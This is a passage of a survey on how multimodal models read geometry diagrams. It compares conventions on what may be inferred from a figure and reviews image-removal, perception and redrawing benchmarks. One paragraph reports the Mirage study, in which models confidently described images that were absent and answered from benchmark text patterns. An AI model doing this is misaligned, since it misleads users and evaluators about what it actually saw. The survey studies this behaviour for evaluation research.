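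For unmarked features, the classroom rule is close to Manders's distinction between exact and co-exact properties. Dimmel and Herbst report that teachers rely on diagrams to convey order, incidence (which points lie on which lines) and separation (which points lie on which side of a line), but don't let students infer from appearance that two segments are equal or two lines are parallel. Harriman and colleagues likewise say that students can read betweenness and intersection off a diagram, but not congruence or perpendicularity. They add that many students wrongly assume the diagram is to scale.

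Teachers apply this rule even to proofs meant to be general. Dimmel and Herbst's example is a proof about the angle bisectors of a parallelogram. Teachers expect the diagram to show that the bisectors meet, and whether they meet inside or outside the parallelogram. The text doesn't settle the second point. In a parallelogram ABCD, the bisectors of the angles at A and B meet inside if AD is longer than half of AB, and outside if it is shorter. A strict proof would have to cover both cases or explain why the difference doesn't matter. According to Dimmel and Herbst, teachers don't require this because it would make learning to write proofs even harder. That is sensible, but it means a proof that earns full marks in class may fail by the standards of system E.

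Dimmel and Herbst later tested the hypothesis that teachers expect different amounts of detail for steps that follow from written statements and for steps that a diagram conveys. In *What Details Do Teachers Expect From Student Proofs?* (2018), they randomly assigned 44 secondary school teachers to three groups, which watched and rated depictions of a teacher checking students' proofs. The participants gave lower ratings to teaching that departed from the hypothesized expectations. So the distinction is part of how teachers judge proofs, even though, as the 2015 paper observes, schools seldom teach students explicitly how to read diagrams.

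### Rules written for models

Researchers who convert diagrams into text for a model have to spell out rules that teachers can leave unspoken. *Geoparsing* pairs about 29,000 diagrams with descriptions in a formal language and includes the prompts used to get such descriptions from multimodal models.

The model may judge by appearance which points lie on a line or circle. Under the prompt for points and lines, it must list every labelled point on a straight segment in the order in which the points appear, which gives a single entry, "line B F C E", in the problem about FH. Under another prompt, it must list every labelled point on the circumference of each circle. Perpendicular and parallel lines come under a stricter rule, labelled "Strict Symbolism" in the prompt. The model may report a right angle only if the figure has a square mark or the text states it, and parallel lines only if the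 figure has arrow marks or the text states that they are parallel. The prompt includes an explicit instruction to ignore lines that merely look parallel.

These rules resemble the GRE's, but the formal language can't record which side of line AB point C is on, which the GRE lets a solver read off the figure. In the circle problem, the description would list A, B and C as points on the circle around O and give angle AOB as 100°, so angle ACB could be either 50° or 130°. The prompts don't forbid the model to notice where C is, but a solver would have to go back to the picture to find out.

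Descriptions of this kind can still help. On PGPS9K, adding them raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 (December 2025) from 78.1% to 82.2%. One of the problems it newly solved was the one about FH. Without the description, the model correctly found that EH = 1.5 but gave that as the length of FH.

*GeoReform* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops its rules by trial and error. GPT-5 writes a formal description of each problem according to a written policy, and a smaller model tries to solve the problem given that description. Another model then examines the failures and rewrites the policy. The procedure keeps revisions that improve the results and runs for at most 20 rounds.

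The winning policy is much stricter than the prompts in *Geoparsing*. GPT-5 must describe only what the text and the standard definitions of named figures justify, and ignore features of the diagram that the text doesn't mention. It must not treat points as lying on one line unless the problem states this explicitly or it is inherent in the sides of a polygon. For the problem about FH, that would rule out the line through B, F, C and E, and therefore the sums BC = 6 and EF = 3. The solving model might still find the answer, because it also receives the original diagram.

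The policy isn't fully consistent, either. It requires GPT-5 to ignore the figure but also to match numbered angles to lettered ones, as in "Angle 4 = ∠CED". If the text mentions only angle 4, GPT-5 needs the figure to make that match.

On multiple-choice problems from Geometry3K, a small model, Qwen3VL-2B, scored 56.0% with the final policy, 42.0% with the initial policy and 33.5% with no description. These results don't show that solvers are wrong to trust collinearity in a figure, because the policy also changed in several other ways, such as adding properties of named figures, and the procedure selected for correct answers, not justified premises. Leaving facts out can help simply because extra facts get in the way. In an earlier trial on 200 problems, added descriptions corrected 28 of Qwen3VL-8B's wrong answers but made 13 of its correct answers wrong. *GeoReform*'s restriction is best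 understood as a rule about what helps a particular model, whereas the GRE's rules cover what a solver may assume.

### When judging by eye is the task

Some tests require the solver to judge measurements by looking at the figure, which most of these conventions forbid. In *VisOnlyQA*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask models about the lengths, angles and areas in a drawing. One task, for example, is to choose the size of an angle from five options. The questions need almost no reasoning or mathematical knowledge. For the computer-generated figures, a program calculates the correct answers from the coordinates of the points. If AC and BC happen to be equal in such a drawing, "equal" is the right answer, even though they might differ in another drawing.

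VisOnlyQA's other geometry figures come from MathVista, which draws on Geometry3K among other sources, so the same picture can appear in two different tests. Estimating an angle from the picture is part of the task in VisOnlyQA, but it would be a shortcut in a problem that asks the model to deduce the angle.

In a 2025 version of the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of 23 models, scoring 79.0% on figures from existing datasets and 55.4% on generated ones. People scored 93.5% and 95.0%. These averages also cover charts, chemical structures and three-dimensional scenes. The model scores are probably out of date, since GPT-5.5's estimates closely tracked true lengths and angles in Yang and Chen's experiment. Improvement on this test is not evidence of better deduction, because the test assesses the skill a model would need to get through a deduction problem by measuring the figure.

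### Where the conventions disagree

*Geoparsing* collected its diagrams from textbooks, exam papers and educational websites. A benchmark that pools problems from such sources also mixes their conventions about what may be read off a figure, and a model given only the question and the figure has to guess which convention applies. Even benchmark designers disagree. MathVerse expects models to recognise parallel lines by looking, which *Geoparsing* forbids. A tester who wants to count unsupported steps therefore has to choose a convention first, and should tell the model what it is.

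The table shows whether a solver, or a model writing a description, may take each feature from the figure. The classroom column follows two sources, Dimmel and Herbst, and Harriman and colleagues. "Text only" means the feature counts only if the text states or implies it, and "not stated" means the rules described above don't settle the matter.

| Feature of the figure | GRE | GMAT | US classroom | *Geoparsing* prompts | *GeoReform* policy |
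|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of points along a line | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Text only |
| Several points on one straight line | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Text only |
| Point on a drawn circle | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Text only |
| Side of a line that a point is on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cannot be recorded | Text only |
| Right angle with a square | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Text only |
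| Right angle without a square | No | Not stated | No | No | Text only |
| Parallel lines without arrows | Not stated | Not stated | No | No | Text only |
| Lengths or angles compared by eye | No, except in coordinate systems | For estimates | No | No | Text only |

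## Do models read the figure at all?

These conventions apply only if a model uses the figure. A model that works only from the text can neither misuse the figure's accidental features nor use the permitted ones. The simplest check is to run the model on each problem with and without the figure, keeping the text the same, and compare the two accuracies.

The result depends on the questions as well as on the model. Suppose a test contains many versions of the circle problem with different numbers, and C is on the major arc in half of the figures and the minor arc in the other half. Without the figures, even a model that can apply the theorem perfectly will get only about half of the answers right. But if C is on the major arc in 95% of the figures, a model that always halves the central angle will score 95% without them, and adding the figures can raise its score by at most five percentage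 points.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) makes this precise with a quantity β, the information that the image carries about the answer once the question is known. In the example, β is one bit per problem when the arcs are evenly split and about 0.29 bits when the split is 95 to 5. Training penalises a model for giving a low probability to the correct answer, and this penalty is called the loss. The paper shows that

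(loss of the best model that ignores images) − (loss of the best model that uses them) = β.

When β is small, training does little to make a model use the image, and more data of the same kind won't change that. Across the paper's ten domains, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image on 46% of the questions. The accuracy gain from the image ranged from about 1 point in one domain to 77 in another.

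### Moving information from the text to the figure

MathVerse, the 2024 benchmark, grew out of a similar worry. Zhang and colleagues took 40 problems from each of three existing benchmarks and deleted the text that repeated what the figure showed. For most models, deleting this text lowered accuracy more than removing the figure did.

They then sorted the text of each MathVerse problem into three kinds of information. *Descriptive information* is what anyone can see at a glance, such as a triangle sitting inside a circle. *Implicit properties* are relations such as parallel lines or congruent triangles. *Essential conditions* are measurements and formulas, such as the 100° in the circle problem. Annotators wrote six versions of every problem, removing some of this information from the text and sometimes adding it to the figure. The table shows final-answer accuracy on a sample of 788 problems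 for GPT-4V, the best model they tested, and for ten college students.

| Version | Information in the text, besides the question | Figure | GPT-4V | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | Descriptions, properties, measurements | Original | 54.7% | 71.2% |
| Text-only | Descriptions, properties, measurements | None | 48.7% | 41.7% |
| Text-lite | Properties, measurements | Original | 41.4% | 70.9% |
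| Vision-intensive | Measurements | Original | 34.9% | 61.4% |
| Vision-dominant | Properties | Measurements added | 34.4% | 68.3% |
| Vision-only | None, and the question is in the image too | Properties and measurements added | 31.6% | 66.7% |

GPT-4V lost 6 points without the figure and 13 without the descriptive sentences, even though the figure still showed the same information as those sentences. The students, by contrast, lost almost nothing without the sentences and nearly 30 points without the figure. Zhang and colleagues attribute the students' drop to missing information, but the text-only version was supposed to describe the figure. The descriptions may have had gaps, or people may just find geometry hard without a drawing.

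Qwen-VL-Max and InternLM-XComposer2 did better without the figure on a score that gives 70% of the weight to intermediate steps, as graded by GPT-4V, and 30% to the final answer. But their final-answer accuracy fell without the figure, from 30.7% to 28.9% for Qwen-VL-Max and from 22.3% to 16.5% for InternLM-XComposer2. Their written steps received higher grades, possibly because a solution that never mentions the figure can't misdescribe it.

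The vision-intensive version deletes statements such as "AB is parallel to CD". Under the stricter conventions, a solver can infer this from the figure only if the lines have arrow marks. GPT-4V scored 6.5 points lower on the vision-intensive version than on the text-lite version, and the students scored 9.5 points lower. Some of that loss could come from solvers who saw that the lines looked parallel but correctly didn't assume they were.

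### When the figure is redundant

GPT-4V's small drop on the text-only version shouldn't count against it. If a problem's text determines the answer, a solver can rightly ignore the figure, and a small drop shows that the problem didn't need one.

In tests of five models by Jaiswal and colleagues, adding the figure more than tripled average accuracy on school problems from Geometry3K. On 152 olympiad problems, it raised the same models' average only from 28.9% to 32.1%, and replacing the figure with a careful human description gave 32.4%. The figure probably helped less on the olympiad problems because competition problems usually spell out the whole construction in words.

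To use image removal fairly, then, a tester has to know which problems need their figures. *MathVis-Fine* (2026) has a language model give each problem a score for this:

- 0 if the figure is decorative, as when a graph of a parabola accompanies "solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0".
- 0.5 if it clarifies the text, for example by showing which corner of a triangle is which.
- 1 if it is essential, as when the question asks for the area of a shaded region whose dimensions appear only in the image.

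In *Seeing Is Solving*, Croteau and Heffernan sorted 541 middle-school problems with images by hand. They labelled a figure "Required" if the text alone didn't fix a unique answer without added assumptions, such as symmetry or the equality of unlabelled parts. By this standard, 376 of the figures were required. Another 122 were useful but not required, and the rest were unnecessary or belonged to problems that didn't fit the scheme. A second rater checked 153 of the problems and agreed on whether the figure was required in 88% of cases. That is decent agreement, but even people applying a written definition disagreed about roughly one problem in eight.

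Redundancy between the text and the figure can't explain how a model gets *required* problems right without the figure. The model can't have deduced those answers, so it must have guessed, remembered the problem, or picked up a pattern in the collection, such as C always being on the major arc. If most of a benchmark's problems can be solved from the text, a high score is weak evidence that a model reads figures, even if each solution is legitimate.

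### What newer models do without the figure

Croteau and Heffernan tested six models, dated August 2024 to July 2025, three times on each of the 376 problems that required a figure. With the figure, the models solved between 34.0% (Grok 2) and 57.7% (o4-mini) of the problems in at least two of three attempts. Without it, they declined to answer in 95% to 99% of attempts and answered correctly in fewer than 3%. So nearly all of their success on these problems depended on having the figure.

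The result seems hard to reconcile with *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), which removed the images from six widely used benchmarks. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy, and they rarely pointed out that the images were missing. In a separate test on questions about missing images, the leading models confidently described the nonexistent image more than 60% of the time on average. Most did so 90% to 100% of the time when the prompt included instructions typical of benchmark testing.

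The difference arises partly because Asadi and colleagues used general and medical benchmarks, not geometry, and hadn't removed questions that could be answered from the text alone. They also showed how well a model can do using only patterns in a benchmark's text. They trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on held-out questions.

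The prompts differed too. Croteau and Heffernan had each model fill in a field stating whether the problem was solvable, which prompts it to check for missing information. Asadi and colleagues asked the question as if the image were there. When they told GPT-5.1 that it had no image and should guess, its accuracy fell. An image-removal score therefore depends partly on whether the prompt lets the model say it can't solve the problem. A refusal also doesn't always mean the model has detected that the figure is missing, since Grok 4 declined 32% of attempts even when the figure was present.

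*FormalAnalyticGeo* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of more recent models' geometry scores with and without the figure. The team generated 7,043 problems about circles, ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas, and aimed to split each problem's conditions between text and figure with no overlap, so that a solver would need both. Without the figure, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 77.6% to 36.0%, GPT-5.2 from 73.1% to 42.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 72.0% to 38.0%. All three models date from late 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

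Drops of 31 to 42 points are strong evidence that these models take information from figures. The remaining 36% to 42% is harder to interpret. If the split worked perfectly, a model with only the text should hardly ever get the exact number. But the generating program checks its answers against solutions worked out from the text alone, so at least some of the texts must contain everything needed to solve the problem.

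The answer key also contains errors, because the program obtained the answers by measuring the drawn figures. Xu and colleagues solved 164 of the problems by hand and found that 82.3% of the measured answers were within 5% of the exact ones. A model's answer must be within 1% of the key to count. If that sample is typical, a solver who deduced every answer perfectly would score no more than about 82%, which makes Gemini 3 Flash's 77.6% look better. Where the exact answer and the key disagree, a model gets credit for matching the measurement rather than for deducing the exact answer.

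At least one of the published results that point the other way is hard to believe. In *MathSight*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested models on 661 university problems, most of them in calculus. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 50.5% without the image and 40.9% with it, which they take as evidence that the model treats images as noise. But Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has only 3 billion parameters, scored 61.7% without the image, well above GPT-5's 45.4% with it. An error in the scoring or the data is much more likely than a model that small being the best of those tested when it can't see the image.

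### Asking only about the figure

If a model's accuracy drops when the figure is removed, the model got something from the figure but may not have read it well. Several test suites, including MathLens, therefore include questions that need little or no mathematics.

*MATHGLANCE* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,609 questions about 1,198 images, about two thirds of them plane geometry. The study later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR as *Math Blind* (2026). Models must name a shape, count objects, identify the relation between two objects, or give the coordinates of a box around an object. On the plane geometry questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the better general models in the original version, named 56% of shapes correctly, counted correctly 51% of the time, got 52% of relations right and located only 18.5% of objects.

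The location result is the most striking, but probably the least important for solving problems, because nobody needs pixel coordinates to apply the inscribed-angle theorem. *Math Blind* reports that training on descriptions of diagram structure improved performance on the location task by 79%, but raised scores on four public reasoning benchmarks by only 3% to 4%. Failing on half of the relations is more worrying, because a diagram's configuration consists of relations.

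*GeoBench* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests separately whether models can read numbers and relations from a figure. Its numerical questions ask which of four measurements appears in the figure. Its structural questions ask which of four relations holds, with wrong options such as "D, E and F are not collinear" when they are. GPT-4o scored 66.7% on the numerical questions but 23.0% on the structural ones, slightly below chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.0% and 60.0%, and o3 scored 81.0% and 74.8%. Human experts scored 100% on both.

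So a model could read labels well but fail to work out how the labelled objects fit together. In the circle problem, such a model would find the 100° but couldn't identify which arc C was on. The text also partly gave away the numbers. Without the figure, Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 51% of the numerical questions correctly, about twice the chance rate, but only 23% of the structural ones.

A model can also recognise a shape without being able to count its sides. *Forgotten Polygons* (Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2025) showed 13 models plain regular polygons and asked them to name each shape and give its number of sides. GPT-4o named 92% of the heptagons correctly but gave the right number of sides for only 58%. Every language model in the study answered perfectly when asked in words how many sides a heptagon has, so a gap in that knowledge doesn't explain the errors. When the models got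 the count wrong, they tended to answer six or eight, the numbers for more familiar shapes.

On irregular polygons, which have no familiar name to rely on, GPT-4o counted the sides correctly 7% of the time. When Rudman and colleagues labelled the corners and told the model to refer to the labels, it got 93% right, but it could do this by counting letters, which isn't quite the same as counting sides. On MathVerse problems, which require more than counting, a similar prompt raised the accuracy of four models by about 5% on average.

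All of these perception scores come from models from 2025 or earlier. The newest models probably see better. GPT-5.5's estimates of single lengths and angles suggest this, but one angle on a blank canvas is easier to read than a figure with a dozen labelled points. *CVIF* (2026) still names perception errors as the main cause of failure in geometry, but the studies it cites for this are from 2025.

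### Telling a misreading from an unsupported reading

When a model has looked at the figure but its solution contains a bad step, a scorer can classify the step by finding the first statement about the figure that the error depends on and comparing it with the drawing. If the statement doesn't match the drawing, the model has made a perception error. If it does match, the scorer has to check whether the text, the marks or the convention in force allow it as a premise. If they don't, the step is unsupported.

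For a computer-generated figure, the coordinates can show whether a statement is true of the drawing, but errors about exact properties are still hard to classify. If AC and BC in the circle problem differ by 1% on the page, "AC = BC" is false of the drawing, though even a careful viewer wouldn't notice. It makes sense to count assuming AC = BC as an unsupported step rather than a perception error, because seeing the figure more accurately wouldn't justify the premise.

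The scorer also has to consider that the statement may not have come from the figure. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between models' descriptions of real images and of missing ones. A model may write "the figure shows C on the major arc" because that is where C usually is. Running the problem again without the figure will show whether the model still writes this, but even if it does, it may have used the figure the first time. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which searches inside models for signs that a description didn't come from the image, treats this comparison only as a proxy.

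Croteau and Heffernan audited solutions to 83 problems on which the reasoning models and the other models they tested disagreed. They found that the model had misread the figure in 15 of 68 correct answers from the reasoning models and 8 of 15 from the others. These rates don't apply to all problems, because the audit covered only problems on which the models disagreed. Their "visual misread" category includes misinterpreting relations such as parallel lines, but they have no category for a relation that the model read correctly but had no justification for using. They would probably have recorded no error for a solution that used such a relation if its answer was right and its explanation tidy.

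Replacing the figure with a description doesn't fully solve this either. *Can Reasoning and Image Description Enhance Yes/No Visual Mathematical Understanding?* (2026) gives examples of model-written descriptions that add false details or leave out necessary ones. Jaiswal and colleagues found that models averaged 42.1% on Geometry3K when using their own descriptions, slightly below their score with the figures, and 73.2% when using human descriptions. They attribute the higher score with human descriptions to the removal of perception errors.

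But a person describing a geometry figure also chooses what to mention. They will write that C is on the major arc but probably won't add that AC and BC look about equal. The description then corrects what the model misread, but it also leaves out appearances the model might have relied on. A tester could separate these effects by writing two accurate descriptions, one limited to permitted features and one that also reports the apparent equality. If a model solves the problem from the first description but assumes AC = BC when given the second, misreading the figure can't explain the error.

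## Does the answer change when only accidental features are redrawn?

A tester can redraw a figure so that its accidental features change and its permitted features stay the same. A model that reasons only from permitted features should give the same answer for both figures. Unlike describing the figure in words, redrawing it doesn't require the tester to choose which features to mention.

### How to redraw a problem

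The tester first lists the features a model is permitted to rely on. In the inscribed-angle problem, these are that A, B and C lie on a circle with centre O, that angle AOB is labelled 100°, and that C is on the major arc. Tran and colleagues, who test whether models can redraw historical diagrams, never count coordinates, lengths, angle measures or layout as facts in such lists. For a test problem, the list must also include printed measurements and which side of a line a point is on. Tran and colleagues do not score the side, but the circle problem depends on it.

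The next step is to find new coordinates that fit the list. Let the circle have radius 1 and centre (0, 0), and measure positions on it in degrees anticlockwise from (1, 0). If A is at 220° and B is at 320°, angle AOB is 100° and the chord AB is horizontal, at a height of about −0.64. C can go anywhere between −40° and 220°, because all those points are above the chord.

Redrawing figures with more points requires a program. *GeoLoom* (2025) repeatedly moves the free points, recalculates the points that depend on them, and looks for positions that violate the constraints as little as possible. *GeoSDF* (2025) produces several different drawings from one problem's constraints. The tester still has to check that each drawing has the right configuration. In the circle problem, the equations OA = OB = OC and ∠AOB = 100° hold wherever C is on the circle, so keeping C on the major arc also requires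 an inequality that places C above chord AB.

Finally, the tester renders both drawings in the same style, gives each to the model with the same question, and compares the answers with the key.

Suppose the original diagram has C at 90°, the top of the circle, where AC = BC. Moving C to 160° makes AC and BC unequal and puts the centre O outside triangle ABC. Triangle AOC now has base angles of 60°, and triangle BOC has base angles of 10°. Angle ACB is now the difference between them, which is still 50°. A model that always adds them will answer 70°.

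### Three rates

In the formulas below, n(…) is the number of problems that meet the condition in brackets. The *stability rate* is how often a model stays correct when only accidental features change:

stability = n(correct on the original and on the accidental redrawing) / n(correct on the original).

The *update rate* is how often the model moves to the new correct answer when a permitted feature changes, as when C crosses to the minor arc:

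update = n(correct on the original and on the changed problem) / n(correct on the original).

The *display rate* concerns figures that are not to scale, such as the circle problem with angle AOB drawn at 80° but labelled 100°. The tester tells the model that the figure may not be to scale and counts how often it gives the measured value, in this case 40°:

display = n(answer matches the value on the page) / n(figures drawn off scale).

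The table shows what three ways of answering the circle problem would produce.

| Drawing | Correct answer | Measuring the page | Halving 100° without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| C at 90°, to scale | 50° | 50° | 50° |
| C at 160°, to scale | 50° | 50° | 50° |
| C on the minor arc, to scale | 130° | 130° | 50° |
| C on the major arc, AOB drawn at 80° | 50° | 40° | 50° |
| C on the minor arc, AOB drawn at 80° | 130° | 140° | 50° |

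A model that accurately measures to-scale drawings will give the same answer however often the tester redraws the figure with C elsewhere on the major arc, and so will a model that ignores the drawing. Moving C this way therefore exposes neither shortcut. The last drawing is the most informative because each way of answering gives a different number.

The same ambiguity affects a result in MathSight. Wang and colleagues resized hand-drawn and photographed figures, found that accuracy hardly changed, and concluded that models rely little on fine visual detail. But size is an accidental feature, so a perfect solver's accuracy wouldn't change either.

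The drawn value should also be one that a model is unlikely to give without measuring the diagram. In the circle problem, 40° is a poor choice because triangle AOB has a 100° angle at O, which makes its base angles 40°. A model that confuses angle ACB with one of them will appear to have measured. Drawing AOB at 64° would make the displayed value of ACB 32°, far from both 40° and the correct answer, 50°. The tester can also count how often the model answers 32° when the figure is to scale.

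The stability and update rates count correct answers rather than matching ones because a model can repeat a mistake. In *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry*, Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 158 text-only problems in equivalent Euclidean, coordinate and vector forms. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer to all three forms on 63% of the problems. That answer was correct on 40% of all problems and wrong on 23%.

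### Redrawn figures in MathLens

MathLens, the benchmark in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, comes closest to carrying out this procedure for geometry. It takes 926 problems from FormalGeo-7K, which states each problem in both words and a formal language. A program turns the formal statements into equations. For example, if A is p units right and q units up from B, and C is r units right and s units up from B, then "AB is perpendicular to BC" becomes pr + qs = 0.

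The program then starts from random coordinates and adjusts them until they fit all the equations. If ten attempts fail, it drops the problem. Two of the researchers checked the drawings by hand and kept 56% of the candidates. Most of the rejected candidates had invalid or hard-to-read drawings. The questions leave out whatever the diagram shows, so the model has to use the diagram.

Each problem has eight diagrams. The table gives final-answer accuracy for o3 (April 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 in thinking mode (May 2025) and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025).

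| Diagram | What differs | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Figure from the source collection | 66.8% | 65.6% | 34.7% |
| Rendered | New coordinates and a new drawing style | 61.4% | 64.4% | 33.2% |
| Flipped | Mirror image | 61.7% | 65.6% | 30.6% |
| Rotated | Figure turned, letters upright | 62.9% | 67.0% | 31.4% |
| Renamed | New letters | 57.8% | 61.0% | 29.4% |
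| Lines added | One to three lines between existing points | 51.9% | 51.0% | 26.1% |
| Shapes added | One to three random triangles or quadrilaterals | 49.9% | 55.0% | 28.1% |
| Merged | A second problem's diagram alongside | 55.8% | 51.5% | 26.9% |

Only going from the original figure to the rendered one can change lengths and angles while keeping the configuration fixed. Flipping or rotating a figure preserves every length and angle, renaming changes only the letters, and the other variants add clutter.

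On that one step, o3 lost 5.4 points and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 1.2. Some of the loss may come from accidental features, but the drawing style changed at the same time. Many answers can also change even when the net loss is small. Given these totals, o3's stability rate is at most 92% (61.4/66.8), but it could be as low as 42% if o3 solved mostly different problems in the two versions.

MathLens also reports consistency, the chance that a model gives the same answer to two diagrams of the same problem, whether or not that answer is right. Consistency was 59.0% for o3. If o3 had solved a random set of problems in each version, it would have gotten both versions of a problem right only about 34% of the time. So it probably solved many of the same problems each time, although repeated errors also raise the score.

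Clutter lowered scores much more than new coordinates did. Compared with the rendered figure, adding a few extra lines lowered o3's score by 9.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 13.4. These lines don't change the answer, but they make it harder to see which strokes matter. The drop looks more like a problem of perception than of relying on accidental lengths or angles.

### What training changed

Most of the smaller models in the study are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with further training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate worked solutions. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model try problems and rewards it, typically for correct answers.

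| Model | Further training | Original figures | Rendered figures | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 34.7% | 33.2% | 31.0% |
| VL-Rethinker | RL on image problems | 37.6% | 35.7% | 37.3% |
| Vision-R1 | SFT on image problems | 34.3% | 26.8% | 21.1% |
| Vision-R1 | The same SFT, then RL | 44.5% | 36.0% | 39.4% |
| Revisual-R1 | SFT on text problems | 43.8% | 39.2% | 41.0% |
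| Revisual-R1 | The same SFT, then RL | 51.7% | 45.8% | 46.9% |

After fine-tuning on image problems, Vision-R1's accuracy on the original figures barely changed, but its accuracy on the rendered figures fell by 6.4 points and its consistency by nearly 10. Testing only on the original figures would have missed this decline. After RL, the model scored 9.8 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the original figures but only 2.8 points higher on the rendered ones. The study suggests that fine-tuning on image problems makes models overfit to familiar diagrams.

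RL raised consistency in every family. Some of that increase comes from higher accuracy, because all correct answers to a problem agree. The models also differ in training data and settings, so the type of training may not explain all of the differences between them.

### Changes that should alter the answer

*DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of this kind, has 501 programs, each of which can generate many versions of one question. All but 31 of the programs draw a new picture each time. The researchers tested 14 models of the time, including GPT-4o, on ten versions from each program. They compared average accuracy, the share of all 5,010 questions answered correctly, with *worst-case accuracy*, the share of programs for which a model got all ten versions right. For every model, worst-case accuracy was close to half the average or lower.

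A model that gets each version right 90% of the time, independently, will get all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so a low score for getting all ten right sounds worse than it is. Zou and colleagues therefore also repeated questions unchanged to separate random slips from fixed mistakes. One question showed a graph of |x − a| and asked whether the function is differentiable at x = 0. GPT-4o always answered one version correctly but gave the same wrong answer to another on 90% of repeats. Across the other eight versions with a shifted graph, it kept placing the corner at x = 0 and got seven wrong.

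DynaMath mixes changes that should alter the answer, such as new numbers or a different function, with changes that shouldn't, such as a new colour. Its scores therefore combine how well models keep an answer that should stay the same with how well they update one that should change. Only 15% of its questions are about plane geometry, and the models it tested are now far out of date. *DynaSolidGeo* (2025) applies the same approach to solid geometry.

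*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested in isolation whether newer models update their answers when the image changes. It used 687 pairs of images, each with the same question but one change to the image that alters the correct answer. The changes affect counts, printed values, positions and visible rules, such as the angle of a mirror. MathVision, a visual maths benchmark, supplied 172 of the pairs, but the test isn't mainly about geometry.

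| Model | Both images correct | Same answer to both, when at least one was correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 23.3% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (2025) | 26.5% | 47.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 (2026) | 41.6% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 57.2% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 78.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | 81.2% | 7.3% |

The 2026 models in the table seldom repeated an answer after the evidence changed. Kimi K2.6 repeated itself least, but it still answered both images correctly in fewer than half of the pairs. GPT-5.5 solved 68.0% of the pairs that changed position or orientation, the category nearest to moving C across the chord, compared with 86.4% of the pairs that changed a visible attribute such as a printed value.

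These results come from asking about each image in a separate conversation. When Zhu and colleagues showed Qwen3.6-Plus the second image in the same conversation, after it had answered the first, the share of pairs it solved fell from 80.2% to 49.3%. A redrawing test should therefore also use a separate conversation for each drawing.

### Tilted photographs

The camera's angle can change a triangle's apparent shape without anyone redrawing it. For *Tri-Bench*, Bendkhale (2026) laid out 100 triangles inside a one-metre square of tape and photographed each from above and at a tilt, with and without an everyday object in view. In 34% of the 400 photographs, the triangle appears to have a different angle type. For example, an obtuse triangle may look right-angled. That appearance is an accidental feature of the photograph. The prompt describes the border as square, so a model could in principle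 work out the tilt from the border's distortion and correct for it.

Bendkhale asked four models from 2025 to classify each triangle by its sides and by its angles, and to estimate four ratios or differences. They averaged 69.0% when scored against the true triangle and 72.3% when scored against the triangle as it appears in the image. He concluded that the models default to the flat image.

Most of that gap may arise because the models called almost every triangle scalene (no two sides equal). The triangle is scalene in 256 of the photographs but looks scalene in 322. A model that always answers "scalene" therefore scores 64% on this question against the true shapes and 80.5% against the apparent ones, without measuring anything. If the six questions count equally, this 16.5-point difference alone adds about 2.75 points to the overall score, out of an average gain of 3.3.

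GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B's scores rose by only 0.7 and 1.5 points, so their other five answers, taken together, must have matched the true triangle slightly better than the apparent one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gained about 5.6 points, and more of that gain could come from relying on appearance. But they also hardly ever answered "right-angled", which would raise their scores against the apparent shapes because far fewer triangles look right-angled in the photographs than really are.

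Tilting the camera lowered average accuracy from 71.0% to 66.9%. This shows some instability, but a tilted triangle may simply be harder to judge.

### Figures not drawn to scale

No published test seems to measure the display rate on a large set of geometry problems with the configuration held fixed and to-scale figures for comparison. Some studies include off-scale figures but don't test their effect separately. MathLens gives an example in which an obtuse angle is drawn acute to stop models from estimating it by eye, but it reports no separate accuracy for such figures. *MIRROR* (2026) uses a model to check generated diagrams against the text of their problems. The model is instructed to accept a diagram even if a side of length 15 doesn't look longer than one of length 13. Off-scale figures can therefore pass this check, but *MIRROR* doesn't pair them with to-scale versions.

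A tester could build such pairs by solving a similar problem and putting the original labels on its figure. For the circle problem, the similar problem has angle AOB at 64° instead of 100°, and its answer is 32°. A model that measures the drawing should report 32°.

The new measurements must not alter the configuration. In a triangle ABC with an angle of 110° at B, for example, the perpendicular from A meets the line BC beyond B. If the tester draws that angle at 70° and keeps C acute, the meeting point moves onto the side BC. The figure then contradicts the text about the order of the points, so it tests something different from a figure that is only off scale.

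The GMAT's directions state that figures are accurate unless noted otherwise, so under them an off-scale figure without a warning would be unfair. But the warning may itself stop a model from measuring. A low display rate after a warning therefore shows that the model can answer without measuring, but doesn't show that it did so on ordinary figures. To see how much the warning matters, the tester could include it with half of the to-scale figures and half of the off-scale ones, and score the unwarned off-scale cases separately.

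### Unfamiliar styles and hard-to-read figures

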